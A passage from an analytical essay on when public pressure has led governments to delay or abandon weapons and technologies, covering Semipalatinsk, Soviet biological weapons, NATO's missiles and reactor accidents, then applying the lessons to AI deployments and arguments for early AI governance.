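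Suleimenov headed the official Writers' Union, so the movement had a leader with official standing. Its members took steps that might have sent them to prison a few years earlier. After a test on 4 October, they got a meeting at the defence ministry in Moscow and held a press conference for foreign journalists, according to a chronology in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

Coal miners in Karaganda, on strike for better conditions, gave the movement economic power by adding an end to nuclear testing to their demands. After a test on 19 October 1989, they warned that "if there is even one more, the strike will continue" and that other large enterprises would join (Vlast's *Kazakhstan marks 36 years since the last nuclear test at the Polygon*). No further tests took place at Semipalatinsk. By the movement's account, the military had planned 18 tests there that year and carried out seven.

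#### Protest or collapse

The Soviet Union fell apart soon afterwards, which makes it harder to credit the protesters with closing the site. Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed it on 29 August 1991, eight days after a coup in Moscow failed and left the central government too weak to stop him. He thanked the movement by name, as the Wilson Center notes, but he also gained from taking control of a military site on his republic's land. Gorbachev was also sympathetic to a test ban. He had unilaterally stopped Soviet tests for 18 months from August 1985, then resumed them because the United States would not stop its own.

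The movement deserves most of the credit for the halt in testing after October 1989, but the permanent closure owes more to the collapse of the state. The last explosion at Semipalatinsk came almost two years before the coup, while Moscow still controlled its army and nuclear programme. The military was still interested in testing. In October 1990 it held a test on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, far from Kazakh voters, and in 1991 its engineers placed another device in a tunnel at Semipalatinsk. They never fired it, and specialists destroyed it with ordinary explosives in 1995.

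The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya. Neither Kazakhstan nor Russia has held one since independence, though campaigners in Semipalatinsk deserve only a little of the credit for Russia's restraint.

The table treats the two French episodes separately because the pressure and the results were different.

| Case | Evidence | Who applied pressure | Military value | Substitute available | Delay or change obtained | Whether it lasted |
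|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, 1954–63 | Sick islanders and fishermen; strontium-90 in teeth | Japanese public, non-aligned governments, scientists, American campaigners | High | Underground tests | Delay of about 34 months, then relocation | The moratorium collapsed; the ban on atmospheric tests held |
| Neutron bomb, 1977–81 | Press report on a budget item | European public and politicians, with a Soviet campaign | Disputed | Existing nuclear warheads | Assembly delayed by about three years; modification, with storage only in the United States | Assembly went ahead in 1981; the weapon never went to Europe |
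| French tests, 1973–75 | Fallout readings abroad | Australia, New Zealand, trade unions | High | Underground tests | Relocation, perhaps sooner than planned | Yes |
| French tests, 1995–96 | France's own announcement | Pacific governments, Tahitians, consumers | Moderate | Computer simulation | Modification, with six tests instead of up to eight | Yes; France has not tested since |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Medical studies; reports on prototypes | Red Cross, Human Rights Watch, Sweden | Low | Ordinary weapons and other lasers | Abandonment of a narrowly defined weapon | Yes, as far as public records show |
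| Semipalatinsk, 1989–91 | Gas leak; illness among villagers | Kazakh public, miners, leaders of the republic | High | Novaya Zemlya, in part | Tests cancelled; relocation, then abandonment of the site | Yes |

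## Where pressure failed, and the conditions that separate the cases

In 1990 public protest was keeping the Soviet government from conducting nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk. The same government was lying to the United States and Britain about a secret biological weapons programme, which neither it nor its Russian successor ever fully opened to inspection.

### Soviet biological weapons, 1990–96

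The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, and then expanded its programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network that came to include more than 40 institutes and factories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

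Public accusations did not help. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that in 1984 the US government accused Moscow of keeping an offensive biological programme. The accusation was correct, but the same passage also accused the Soviet Union of involvement in toxin attacks, the "yellow rain" claim that was already losing credibility.

Much better evidence arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The American and British ambassadors privately delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. According to slides on the programme's history from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre (2013), the two governments wanted to settle the matter quietly and avoid weakening Gorbachev.

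Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show what happened inside the government. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that sharing information would contradict years of denials, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. After the joint protest, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

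The prospect of inspection had some effect. CISSM reports that by November 1986 the Politburo was planning to destroy its stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons, because talks on chemical weapons might bring foreign inspectors. Much of this amounted to hiding evidence, and the military put off the deadlines until 1990 while advanced research continued.

#### Inspectors at the wrong sites

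Gorbachev let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, describes the visits in the Verification Yearbook (2002). Long negotiations had given the institutes time to clean up. At one, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At another, the hosts said that an enclosed milling machine was for grinding salt.

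President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and he ordered the programme to end. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued the Trilateral Statement, which opened non-military sites to visits at any time. The Maryland slides say that it also promised access to military sites, but the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that working groups would only consider such visits. The newspaper's version fits what followed, since Western inspectors never entered a military site. In 1993 and 1994 they returned to one of the four institutes and visited three new sites, all of which held evidence of large-scale production or weapons work since 1975.

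Russia insisted on equal access to American and British sites. The American drug company Pfizer admitted Russian inspectors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly writes that the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. If so, the effort to expose one violation helped to block inspections that might have detected others. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to Washington about the talks, but nobody replied and the process ended.

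Kelly still credits the process with encouraging Yeltsin's admission and some dismantling at Obolensk, one of the main institutes, but adds that other sites changed their work partly because they had run out of money. David Franz, an American who took part in the talks, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that trying to force confessions had been a mistake and that scientific cooperation would have worked better. He may be right about the laboratory directors, but it is harder to see what cooperation would have offered the generals. A private protest kept the decision rule's K, the political penalty for going ahead, close to zero for them.

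### NATO's missiles, 1979–87

In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe in response to the new Soviet SS-20, and offered to negotiate at the same time. The missiles met as much public opposition as any weapon of the Cold War. Organisers counted more than a million demonstrators across West Germany on one Saturday in October 1983. A week later about 550,000 people marched in The Hague, in a country of 14 million.

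The deployment went ahead. Helmut Kohl in West Germany and Margaret Thatcher in Britain had both won elections that year while supporting the missiles. The West German parliament approved them on 22 November by 286 votes to 226, the first ones arrived within days, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. Protest did delay the Dutch government's decision until November 1985. The Dutch missiles never arrived, because in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished the whole class of missile.

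Historians disagree about what the protesters contributed to that treaty. Reagan's admirers credit NATO's firmness, pointing out that Moscow eventually agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles in exchange for 846 American ones. Wittner gives protest a large share of the credit, as he does for the 1963 test ban. Reagan had proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up these missiles, partly to calm European opinion. Some of his officials liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse it. Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in *Did "Peace Through Strength" End the Cold War?* (1991) that the idea came largely from the West German left, and that Gorbachev accepted it because his views on security had changed.

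These explanations account for different parts of the outcome. Protest helps explain why the United States had made an offer it could not easily withdraw, but not why Moscow accepted it in 1987 after rejecting it in 1981. Without the missiles, NATO would also have had less to trade. The protesters got what they had asked for, but four years late and after a deployment they had tried to prevent.

### Two reactor accidents

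The British think tank Chatham House (2026) argues that fast progress on global AI rules may have to wait for a crisis. It cites the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to international agreement on nuclear safety. Many people who hope for a useful warning shot from AI also have Chernobyl in mind, but an earlier accident gives them reason to be careful with that example.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. A presidential commission blamed poor training and confusing control rooms as well as faulty equipment, and the US regulator tightened its rules on training and emergency planning. Power companies set up an institute whose inspectors compared plants. Other countries studied the accident and changed some of their procedures. No government came under pressure to sign an international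 agreement, because the harm had stayed in Pennsylvania.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing. On 28 April, radiation set off alarms at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials traced the radiation to the east and questioned Moscow, which announced the accident that evening. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one requiring states to notify others of an accident whose radiation may cross a border and one on emergency help.

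When governments wanted binding rules after Chernobyl, negotiators finished them in less than four weeks that summer because they could start from existing IAEA guidelines. The agency's experts had written these after Three Mile Island, and it published the guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and those on reporting accidents across borders in 1985. Governments had left both voluntary. The IAEA's existence alone does not explain the speed, since the agency also existed in 1979, before it had these guidelines.

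The conventions are also narrow confidence-building measures. The notification duty excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily. Neither convention made any state close a reactor or build a safer one. The Soviet Union restarted two of Chernobyl's surviving reactors that same autumn, and the plant's last reactor ran until December 2000. Russia still operates modified reactors of the same type. The domestic reforms after Three Mile Island changed how a government ran its reactors more than the treaties after Chernobyl did.

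A plan that is ready when a shock comes can also fail completely. Hatz writes that between 1944 and 1951, the atomic bomb made governments take seriously the idea of handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The United States proposed such a scheme, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one study Hatz reviews, because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent.

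### Eight conditions and their counterexamples

The table tests eight conditions that might explain why pressure works. For each, it gives one case that fits and two that do not.

| Condition | Present, and the government changed course | Present, but it did not | Absent, and it changed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear attribution | French fallout, 1973–75 | Soviet biological weapons | SyRI, whose workings nobody outside could see |
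| Harm across borders | Atmospheric tests | The Medicare breach, so far | Semipalatinsk |
| Low military value | Blinding lasers | Soviet biological weapons, arguably | Atmospheric tests |
| An available substitute | England's exam algorithm | NATO's 1983 missiles | SyRI |
| A divided government | American test moratorium, 1958 | Soviet biological weapons | French tests, 1995–96 |
| An institution ready to act | Chernobyl | Autonomous weapons | Neutron bomb |
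| A rival that also stops | Test moratorium, 1958 | Soviet biological weapons | Semipalatinsk |
| Restraint that can be reversed | Neutron bomb | NATO's 1983 missiles | England's exam grades |

*Attribution* matters most after an accident, when a government can deny that it happened. Swedish instruments ended the Soviet silence over Chernobyl in a day. Attribution matters less when a government is proud of its decision, as NATO governments were of their missiles. Even perfect attribution does little if the accusers keep the evidence private, as the British and Americans did with Pasechnik's.

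*Harm across borders* gives foreign governments grounds to object, and the accused government can't dismiss their objections as meddling. Protesters at home don't need such harm to justify their complaints. The Three Mile Island accident did no harm across borders, which is the best explanation for why no treaty followed.

*Low military value* is hard to judge, because a weapon of little use to a country can be very valuable to the organisation that owns it. CISSM says that historians still do not know what the Soviet military planned to do with its germ weapons, or against whom. According to the slides, the programme expanded in the 1970s partly because scientists wanted money for molecular genetics, and the Defence Ministry was unenthusiastic at first. Yet the ministry defended the programme for two decades.

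Having a *substitute* makes restraint easier, and probably explains more of the successes than any other condition. It also explains why those successes were partial, since governments moved their nuclear tests underground instead of ending them. In 1983 NATO already had a substitute in its submarine missiles, but it deployed land-based missiles anyway because it wanted weapons that Europeans and Russians could see.

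A *divided government* helps only if the sympathetic side has some power over the decision. Eisenhower's scientists could dispute the Atomic Energy Commission's claims because they had access to the president and understood the data. Soviet diplomats, by contrast, depended on the Defence Ministry for their facts. Even Yeltsin complained that his officials would not tell him what was going on.

An institution can act quickly only when its members want it to. Although states used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to ban blinding lasers in 1995, 12 years of talks under it have produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons. The negotiating rules are the same, but far more states want autonomous weapons than wanted blinding lasers.

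*A rival that also stops* lowers r, the chance that the rival goes first, but only if the government believes the rival has stopped. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, destroyed its stocks and invited Soviet officials to see the converted laboratories. The Soviet Union expanded its own programme soon afterwards. The security services told some Soviet scientists that the Americans were cheating. A secret monopoly was also attractive in itself. The decision rule leaves this motive out because it is based on the assumption that a government fears a rival's lead more than it wants its own.

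*Reversibility* makes a government more willing to hold back, but it also makes the restraint less secure. Carter could defer the neutron bomb because the decision could be reversed, and Reagan later reversed it. In 1983 reversibility helped the supporters of deployment, who said that NATO could always remove the missiles later. England's ministers, by contrast, raised pupils' grades knowing that they could never lower them again.

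### What so few cases can prove

One counterexample can show that a condition isn't always necessary or sufficient, but not that it makes no difference. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and the roughly 20 cases here are too few to separate their effects. Several of the conditions also tend to occur together. For example, a weapon of low military value usually has a substitute, and rivals will usually give it up too.

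The selection of cases is probably biased towards success, because people write books about campaigns that changed something and forget most of those that didn't. The selection also misses some successes, because when officials shelved a weapon in expectation of trouble, they left no public dispute to study. Hindsight also affects the coding, since it is easy to say that blinding lasers had little military value now that armies have done without them for 30 years.

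The cases are better evidence of how pressure works than of how often it works. Hoffman's documents, for example, show a ministry proposing more openness and withdrawing the proposal within a week, which is more informative than a "yes" in a table.

### Whether pressure binds only open societies

Opponents of restraint often say that protest can only disarm the side that allows it. Western Europeans could march against American missiles, while the Soviet police broke up the few independent groups that objected to Soviet ones. In the worse case of biological weapons, the United States publicly gave up its weapons and the Soviet Union took advantage of this for almost 20 years. The Soviet state was so secretive internally that even a leader who wanted to comply might not have known what to stop.

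The pattern continued after 1991. The US State Department (2025) assesses that North Korea, a member of the biological weapons treaty since 1987, has an offensive programme. North Korea has reported on its activities only once, in 1990, when it said it had nothing relevant to declare. China has reported every year since 1989 without admitting to the programme the United States believes it once had. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* records a similar American finding against Russia. These assessments come from a rival and are based largely on secret intelligence. The State Department says only that it lacks the information to tell whether China's old programme is gone.

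Closed states sometimes give way to pressure. Argentina's junta admitted foreign investigators to get a loan. The Soviet Union signed both Chernobyl conventions on the day they opened, five months after trying to hide the accident. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used the Covid health-code app to stop angry bank customers from travelling to a protest. They turned 1,317 people's codes red, which barred them from public places and transport. Chinese internet users were furious, and the city punished five officials within days. The public had forced the government to correct an abuse of the app, but the app itself stayed in use.

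Open societies can also resist pressure. Robodebt ran for more than three years in a country with a free press, and France tested six nuclear bombs in 1995 and 1996 despite boycotts on several continents. Open and closed states seem to differ mainly in who can find the evidence and who can safely use it. A closed state is most vulnerable to pressure when foreigners can detect the harm themselves or have something it needs. Neither condition applies to a secret military AI project that causes no accidents. The objection is therefore a good argument for demanding verification from both sides, but a weaker one for ignoring domestic critics of systems, such as welfare software, that have nothing to do with a rival state.

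### Three AI deployments

The conditions can be applied to three imaginary but plausible cases.

| Condition | Welfare algorithm | Autonomous weapon in wartime | State-backed frontier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Easy, because an agency signs each decision | Hard, because outsiders can't tell whether a person chose the target | Easy after an accident if the developer keeps records; hard for secret work |
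| Harm across borders | No | Yes, but mostly to an enemy's people | Possible |
| Military value | None | High | High |
| Substitute | Human caseworkers | Piloted drones, which jamming can stop | The previous model |
| Divided government | Likely, once auditors or courts object | Unlikely during the war | Likely, between security officials and those promoting the industry |
| Institution | Courts | A UN forum that needs consensus | None that can inspect |
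| Rival also stops | Irrelevant | No | Only with verification |
| Reversible restraint | Yes | Yes, but soldiers may die in the meantime | Yes, apart from the lost time |

Nearly all the conditions favour critics of the welfare algorithm, and their main problem, as with Robodebt, is time. The Dutch and Australian cases suggest combining claims early and demanding to see how the system works, because a government that refuses to show this may lose for that reason alone. Critics should also expect the government to replace the algorithm with another system.

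Pressure is unlikely to make an army fighting for survival give up an autonomous weapon. It may limit where and how the army uses the weapon, especially if it comes from a country that supplies the army. When the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023, Ukraine promised in writing not to fire them into towns where civilians lived and to record where it used them. An ally could ask for similar terms on autonomous drones, such as human approval for any strike near a town. The army could accept these terms because it would still have the weapon at the front, where jamming is worst.

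The effect of pressure is hardest to predict for the frontier system. A specific fault might persuade a government to delay one release, as happened with Fable 5, but a general halt would need a rival that also stopped and could prove it. If an accident did serious damage in several countries, governments would probably agree first to notify each other of accidents and help in emergencies, as they did after Chernobyl. Campaigners who want more than that should draft an agreement now, in enough detail to sign, and get officials from rival countries to comment on it. Otherwise a crisis may pass before anyone has agreed on a text.

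Deploying a frontier AI system may be irreversible, unlike holding it back. NATO could ship its missiles home and watch the Soviet Union destroy its own, but a government that lets developers publish a dangerous model can't recall the copies.

### Why restraint may become harder

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Part of his argument is political. As companies, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, restricting it will cause them visible losses, while the danger averted stays hypothetical. Investors will have built data centres on the assumption of further progress. AI companies will have more money to spend on lobbying, and perhaps persuasive AI to help them do it.

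Events in 2026 give this some support. The US government had Fable 5 switched off in an afternoon, when it was new. The Pentagon took eight months to stop using Claude, which was already part of its intelligence work, even though the president had ordered it to stop. In the decision rule, dependence raises G, the benefit a government loses by going without. With the invented numbers used earlier, a protest that raises K from 5 to 20 produces a delay. If dependence has meanwhile raised G from 5 to 10, the same protest fails, by 27.5 to 30.

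The other part of the argument is that it is much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to control it afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a project that needs 27,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in three years.

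Barnett sorts the obstacles by how easily governments could reverse them. He calls progress in training methods and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and public dependence on AI difficult to reverse. He considers corporate influence and states' refusal to allow inspections reversible. Refusal of inspections defeated the Trilateral Statement, so the record is less encouraging than his classification suggests. But the START treaties support his view, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under them despite deep distrust.

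Barnett does not measure how fast dependence is growing, and he concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He concludes that governments should act early, by tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. A critic could fairly object to a halt on the grounds that an argument for acting before the evidence arrives would justify restricting almost anything, but that objection is weaker against keeping a record of where the chips are. Barnett's employer campaigns for a halt, but he says these steps would not amount to one.

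Pressure can succeed even when people already depend on a technology. By 1987 refrigerators and spray cans worldwide used the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but governments still agreed to phase out those chemicals because manufacturers were developing replacements. Barnett's plan would similarly let people keep using existing AI systems and restrict only the training of more powerful ones, so nobody would have to give up a tool they already relied on. Critics of a future system can make the same offer, but only before that system is in use.
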